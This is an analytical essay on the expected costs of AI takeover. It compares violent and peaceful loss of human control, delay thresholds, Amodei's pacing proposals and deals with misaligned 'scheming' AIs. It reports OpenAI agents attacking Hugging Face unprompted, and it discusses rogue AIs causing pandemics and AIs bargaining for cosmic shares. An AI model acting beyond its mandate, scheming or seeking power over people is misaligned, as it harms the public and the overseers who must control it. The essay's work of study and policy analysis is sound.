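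Extinction is also easy to count twice. Greenblatt's estimate that half of people would die already includes the 25% chance that everyone does. Adding the two would raise D to 0.75, and for someone with an f of 0.05 and a v of 0.2, the loss from a violent takeover would rise from 0.515 to about 0.75. Extinction can also affect v, because the absence of later people is a separate loss. It hardly lowers v for someone with linear values, but it can bring v close to zero for someone who would be satisfied with humans flourishing around one star.

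The opposite mistake is to count every future with living humans as a good one. That would put the loss from a violent takeover at 0.25, Greenblatt's estimate of the chance of extinction, and the loss from a peaceful one at zero. With f at 0.95 and v at 0.2, the formula gives 0.785 for the violent takeover and 0.76 for the peaceful one. It is also a mistake to assume that any loss of control destroys all long-run value, because that sets v to zero regardless of what the AIs would do.

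Finally, the AI that ends up in control may not be an average one. In the invented population, using the overall average of 0.58 for a violent takeover, instead of 0.37, would make v too high by 0.21, eight times the break-even gap at an f of 0.95. Greenblatt's range of 10–30% already includes a correction for this, so there is no reason to lower it again. Using his range for the peaceful route therefore assumes that AIs that prospered under the law would use the galaxies no better than AIs that seized them.

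## What the answer changes in practice

Someone who only wants to know whether AI takeovers are worth preventing hardly needs the comparison. Greenblatt says in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that, on typical worldviews, people should act much the same whether they expect a takeover to kill 25% of people or 90%, and whether they think extinction is 10% likely or 90% likely. His claim holds for people who give the long run as much weight as he does. With his weight of 0.95 and a v of 0.2, the loss is 0.773 at the lower death toll and 0.805 at the higher one.

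For someone who cares mostly about people alive now (an f of 0.05), the same change in the death toll raises the loss from 0.28 to 0.90. She would want to prevent the takeover either way, but she might accept three times the sacrifice to do so at the higher death toll. The chance of extinction matters even more to someone who gives 60 of her 100 points to human survival, because she would expect to lose 6 of those points at a 10% chance and 54 at a 90% chance.

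Greenblatt's claim covers only takeovers, and we can't extend it to a peaceful loss without checking whose values we are using. He can treat the two outcomes alike, but for the person with an f of 0.05, a peaceful loss is far less bad. She should therefore choose differently from him on how long to delay AI, what to work on and what to offer AIs in return for cooperation.

### How long to wait for safer AI

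In his exchange with Barnett, Greenblatt suggested that longtermists should keep delaying advanced AI until another year of delay would lower the chance of catastrophe by only 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points. He put the threshold at about 1 percentage point for someone who cares only about existing people and sees strongly diminishing returns to living better than Americans do now and to living past age 500.

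*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* shows where such a threshold comes from. Let r be the yearly risk that something other than AI destroys humanity, and x(t) the risk that AI does so if people deploy it after t years. Assume that safely deployed AI ends the other risks. Humanity's overall chance of success is then

P(t) = e^(−rt) × (1 − x(t)).

Waiting raises P as long as x is falling by more than r × (1 − x) a year. If x falls at a steady rate k, the best time to deploy is when

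x = r/(r + k).

With r at 0.1% and k at 10%, people should deploy once the risk from AI is down to about 1%. At that point the risk is falling by about 0.1 percentage points a year, which is the top of Greenblatt's range for longtermists. An r of 0.01% gives the bottom of the range. The threshold applies to this yearly drop, not to the risk that remains, which is ten times as large in this example. Greenblatt's background risk includes wars after which people would build AI less carefully, and gradual shifts of power between countries.

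*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people alive now. Its 9.4-year wait ends when the risk is still about 19% and falling by about two points a year. Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year fits an average of 40 remaining years of life but is too high for the next few years. At 170,000 deaths a day, the current rate is about 0.8% a year. Using that rate would lower the threshold for ending the wait to a fall in risk of less than one point a year, close to Greenblatt's threshold.

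These thresholds don't distinguish between catastrophes. We can get a separate threshold for each outcome by dividing the loss from a year's delay by the loss from that outcome. Suppose a year's delay carries a 0.1% risk of extinction, and that 0.8% of people die in that year who would otherwise have received life-extending medicine. Using the losses already calculated, the table shows how much a year's delay would have to reduce the chance of each outcome to be worthwhile.

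| Values | Violent takeover | Non-violent loss |
|---|---|---|
| The long run matters most (f = 0.95) | 0.18 points | 0.18 points |
| People alive now matter most (f = 0.05) | 1.7 points | 22 points |
| Satiable values (f = 0.5) | 1.3 points | 100 points |

People with satiable values would therefore accept some delay to prevent a violent takeover, but almost none to prevent a peaceful loss. A longtermist has no reason to accept a longer delay for one than for the other, unless she expects selection effects to make the AIs in one case much worse.

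Barnett would go ahead sooner than Greenblatt. He first suggested that longtermists should proceed once the total risk is about 10%, then agreed that how much further delay would reduce the risk matters more than the total. But he would find it intolerable to wait until the total fell below 0.1%. He also thinks much less would be lost if humans were disempowered, which amounts to a higher v and can change the answer even for a longtermist. If v is 0.9 instead of 0.2, the thresholds in the first row rise from 0.18 points to 1.2 for a violent takeover and 1.5 for a peaceful loss.

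Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that most people's preferences would give a threshold perhaps three times the longtermist one. In his view, most people care fairly little about extending old people's lives but a lot about avoiding the collapse of society. If nobody could get the risk below 20%, they might never want anyone to build the AI.

People also disagree about who is responsible for deaths during a delay. One LessWrong commenter compared a government that blocks AI research to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head. Another replied that people have no right to discoveries scientists haven't made yet, and that when someone dies of a disease, we blame the disease, not whoever slowed the research. The surgeon comparison also leaves out that launching a dangerous AI endangers billions of people who haven't agreed to the risk, whereas a surgery patient usually has.

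### The call for an extra year or two

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known recent case for delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve AI, but he didn't ask anyone to stop training models. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He thought that "an extra year or two" before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve alignment. Under his proposal, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

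Amodei gave no figure for how far the risk would fall. Suppose the risk is 10% and two years of work would reduce it to 8%. The starting figure isn't extreme, since The Indian Express, in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, reported that an Anthropic researcher had resigned that week because he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. The fall of one percentage point a year is ten times the upper threshold for longtermists and equals Greenblatt's threshold for someone with satiable, present-centred values.

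The delay is less clearly worthwhile if we count only people alive now. Reducing the risk of extinction by two percentage points saves 160 million of them in expectation, while about 124 million would die of ordinary causes during the two years. The delay saves only 80 million if the catastrophe would kill half of humanity, and nobody if the loss would be peaceful.

The estimate of 124 million deaths is probably too high, because new medicine takes time to reach people and a slowdown wouldn't stop all medical progress. If faster AI would have prevented a quarter of those deaths, a slowdown would mean about 31 million more deaths. Amodei takes this loss seriously. He expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now should ask which catastrophe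 the extra time would prevent. The attack on Hugging Face is a reason to worry about AIs that use force, but it provides little evidence about AIs that would grow rich legally.

In 2024, Barnett accepted that a brief pause could benefit existing people if it made AI much safer, though he doubted it would. Citing work by the economist Chad Jones, he thought delay would probably harm existing people if the risk of extinction was below one in three. In Jones's models, that much risk can be worth taking if people's satisfaction keeps growing with the logarithm of what they consume. If satisfaction levels off, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, unless AI also helps people live longer.

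The value of the extra time also depends on when it comes. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the AIs of that time to learn about dangerous ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In the more detailed models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom similarly assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers can study the system they are about to deploy, then slows as they use up the easier ideas. The best pause in these models is often a few months or a few years, taken once that system is available to study.

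Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. People might see an early pause as pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. Research might move into secret or military projects. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively once the pause ended. The simple threshold leaves out these risks, so a delay that only just meets it may not be worth attempting.

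Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed in November with principles for legislation, including speed limits on using AI to build better AI. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, examined the waiting periods. Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to research how to make future AIs more capable. Amodei also wanted a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could lengthen. Häggström supposed that the world would reach the point of no return after six more generations of AI, in which case the 14-day waits would add a total of 84 days.

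On the same assumptions, the legal waiting period would add 360 to 540 days, which is close to the lower end of Amodei's year or two. A longtermist with Greenblatt's upper threshold would find even an 84-day delay worthwhile if it reduced the risk by about 0.02 points. Häggström objects that Anthropic could do far more, including abandoning the project. The thresholds support part of his objection, because someone who accepts them should keep waiting as long as each further month makes AI sufficiently safer. There is no reason to expect that to stop after 14 days.

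*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause in AI development that bound everyone, and presumes that he wouldn't. He calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also cites AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely, and neither reason depends on what other countries do.

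A pause that binds everyone looks difficult in any case. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected the September proposal and that China's *Global Times* newspaper called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. A company that slows down alone reduces the risk from its own systems, but a less careful rival may take the lead.

Governments may also have reasons to hurry that humanity as a whole doesn't. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* points out that a state worried about its own survival would accept more risk from AI. If it put its chance of destruction at 1% a year, then under the paper's formula it would deploy AI at a risk of about 9%, while humanity would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1%. Sharing a safety technique could then backfire. If the technique cut the risk to 5%, the threatened state might deploy at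 once, before a more patient developer had made AI safer still.

### Choosing what to work on

Delay is only one way to reduce these risks. The table uses the same formula to show how much different changes would be worth if they were certain to happen. It assumes that v is 0.2 on both routes and that a violent takeover would kill half of all people.

| Change | f = 0.95 | f = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
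| Human control replaces a violent takeover | 0.785 | 0.515 |
| Human control replaces a non-violent loss | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| A non-violent loss replaces a violent takeover | 0.025 | 0.475 |
| A violent takeover kills 25% of people instead of 50% | 0.0125 | 0.2375 |
| The AIs in control have a v of 0.3 instead of 0.2 | 0.095 | 0.005 |

Both people gain a lot if humans keep control instead of losing it by force, but preventing a violent takeover doesn't guarantee that humans will keep control. Better computer security might prevent a coup and still leave AIs to acquire the same galaxies through business over the next century. The person with an f of 0.05 would then get 92% of the benefit she hoped for, while the longtermist would get about 3%. So before funding such work, a longtermist needs to consider what would happen after it succeeded.

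Keeping human institutions in charge matters almost as much to her as preventing a coup. This could mean limiting how much of space AIs may own, or keeping governments dependent on their citizens. Someone with satiable values has less reason to protect humanity's share of the cosmos, as long as people keep enough to live well. Such a person should still support the parts of this work that protect people's lives and property, because the 0.04 in the table is based on the assumption that the peace lasts.

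Improving the values of AIs that might gain control also appeals mainly to people with a high f and linear values. To the longtermist, raising v by 0.1 is worth nearly eight times as much as halving the death toll. Greenblatt thinks developers could probably change training in ways that predictably improve AIs' motives, but he would rather have humans keep control and use AI to help them think about what to do next. He has also said that he might come to see work on AI values as more effective than preventing takeover, and that he was partly deferring to others on this. He had spent about one working day on how much worse AI control would be than human control, and guessed that the people he would defer to had spent less than three years on it combined. Because so much depends on v, more research on that question could be one of the best uses of a longtermist's resources.

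Reducing the number of deaths is a better aim for people who care mostly about the present, or who want humanity to survive for its own sake. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* says that if many rogue AIs were at large, one of them might benefit from starting a pandemic. Defences against pandemics could therefore save lives even if AIs eventually took over. Safeguards that weaken AIs without stopping them could increase deaths, since Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill more people in order to take over.

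People who put v near 1 should also concentrate on violence, whatever value they give f. Those most worried about cosmic suffering should give more attention to threats between AIs and to AIs whose values are close to ours but dangerously wrong.

The table shows how valuable each change would be but leaves out how hard it is to achieve. A longtermist should still work on pandemic defences if they are a hundred times easier to improve than AI values. Some work also helps with several of the changes. For example, methods that reveal an AI's real goals would help people stop a coup, choose which AIs to trust with power and check whether training had improved the AIs' values.

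### Offering AIs a share

People could also reduce the risk of violence by giving AIs something to lose. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose this in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that people and misaligned AIs would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would do better by trying to disable the other, whatever the other did, even though both would prefer peace to a fight. A ban on mistreating AIs would hardly change this. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies can. Both sides could then profit from a long series of small trades that a war would end.

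Such rights could prevent a violent takeover by making a non-violent loss more likely. AIs allowed to own property can lawfully acquire more of it until they hold almost everything. For someone who cares mainly about people alive now or has satiable values, this would still be much better than a violent takeover. Someone with Greenblatt's weights would gain little unless the law also limited what AIs could own, for instance by reserving most of space until people had decided how to use it.

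Other proposals would reward AIs for specific help. In *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris consider deals with misaligned AIs that are still too weak to have a good chance of taking over. Such an AI might admit that it is misaligned, or work honestly on safety, in return for resources later. It has a reason to accept because developers may soon replace it with an AI that has different aims.

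How much of the cosmos is worth trading for peace depends on both sides' values. Suppose an AI with linear values has a 25% chance of taking the whole cosmos by force and otherwise gets nothing. It would want at least a quarter of the cosmos in return for peace. For someone with Greenblatt's weights, giving up that quarter loses 0.19 (0.25 × 0.76), while refusing leaves an expected loss of 0.196 (0.25 × 0.785). The deal is hardly worth making, because when both sides have linear values, it prevents only the deaths and damage of a fight.

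The person with an f of 0.05 would lose 0.01 by making the same deal but avoid an expected loss of 0.129. A satiable AI would change the result even for the longtermist. If it were content with one galaxy out of 20 billion, she could remove almost all the risk and give up almost nothing.

She might also do well to compensate a weak AI for information. Giving it 1% of the cosmos would lose her 0.0076, which is worthwhile if its confession or research reduces the chance of a later takeover by more than about one percentage point. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggests that impatient AIs would care less about taking over, because much of the reward from a takeover comes late, and would be more willing to accept deals. But they would also want to be compensated early, perhaps before people could check what they had done.

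Neither side can easily trust the other to keep such a bargain. People would be promising galaxies that nobody owns, on behalf of governments that don't exist yet, and the AI couldn't go to court if the promise were broken. Developers also control almost everything an AI sees and often test it with invented situations, so it may reasonably suspect that an offer is another test. Developers can't guarantee that a promise will still be honored a thousand years from now, but they could make their promises more believable by always keeping small ones, never lying in messages marked as sincere, and giving money to trustees with a legal duty to pay the AI.

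People have even less security if the AI grows stronger, because it could work honestly while it depended on them and stop once it no longer did. The trades that Salib and Goldstein describe discourage cheating only while each side expects to gain from future trade, and people may eventually have nothing AIs want. People would therefore be safer if AIs delivered first, while people could still withhold payment. But the AIs would then have to trust people to pay, so they have the same reason to want payment first.
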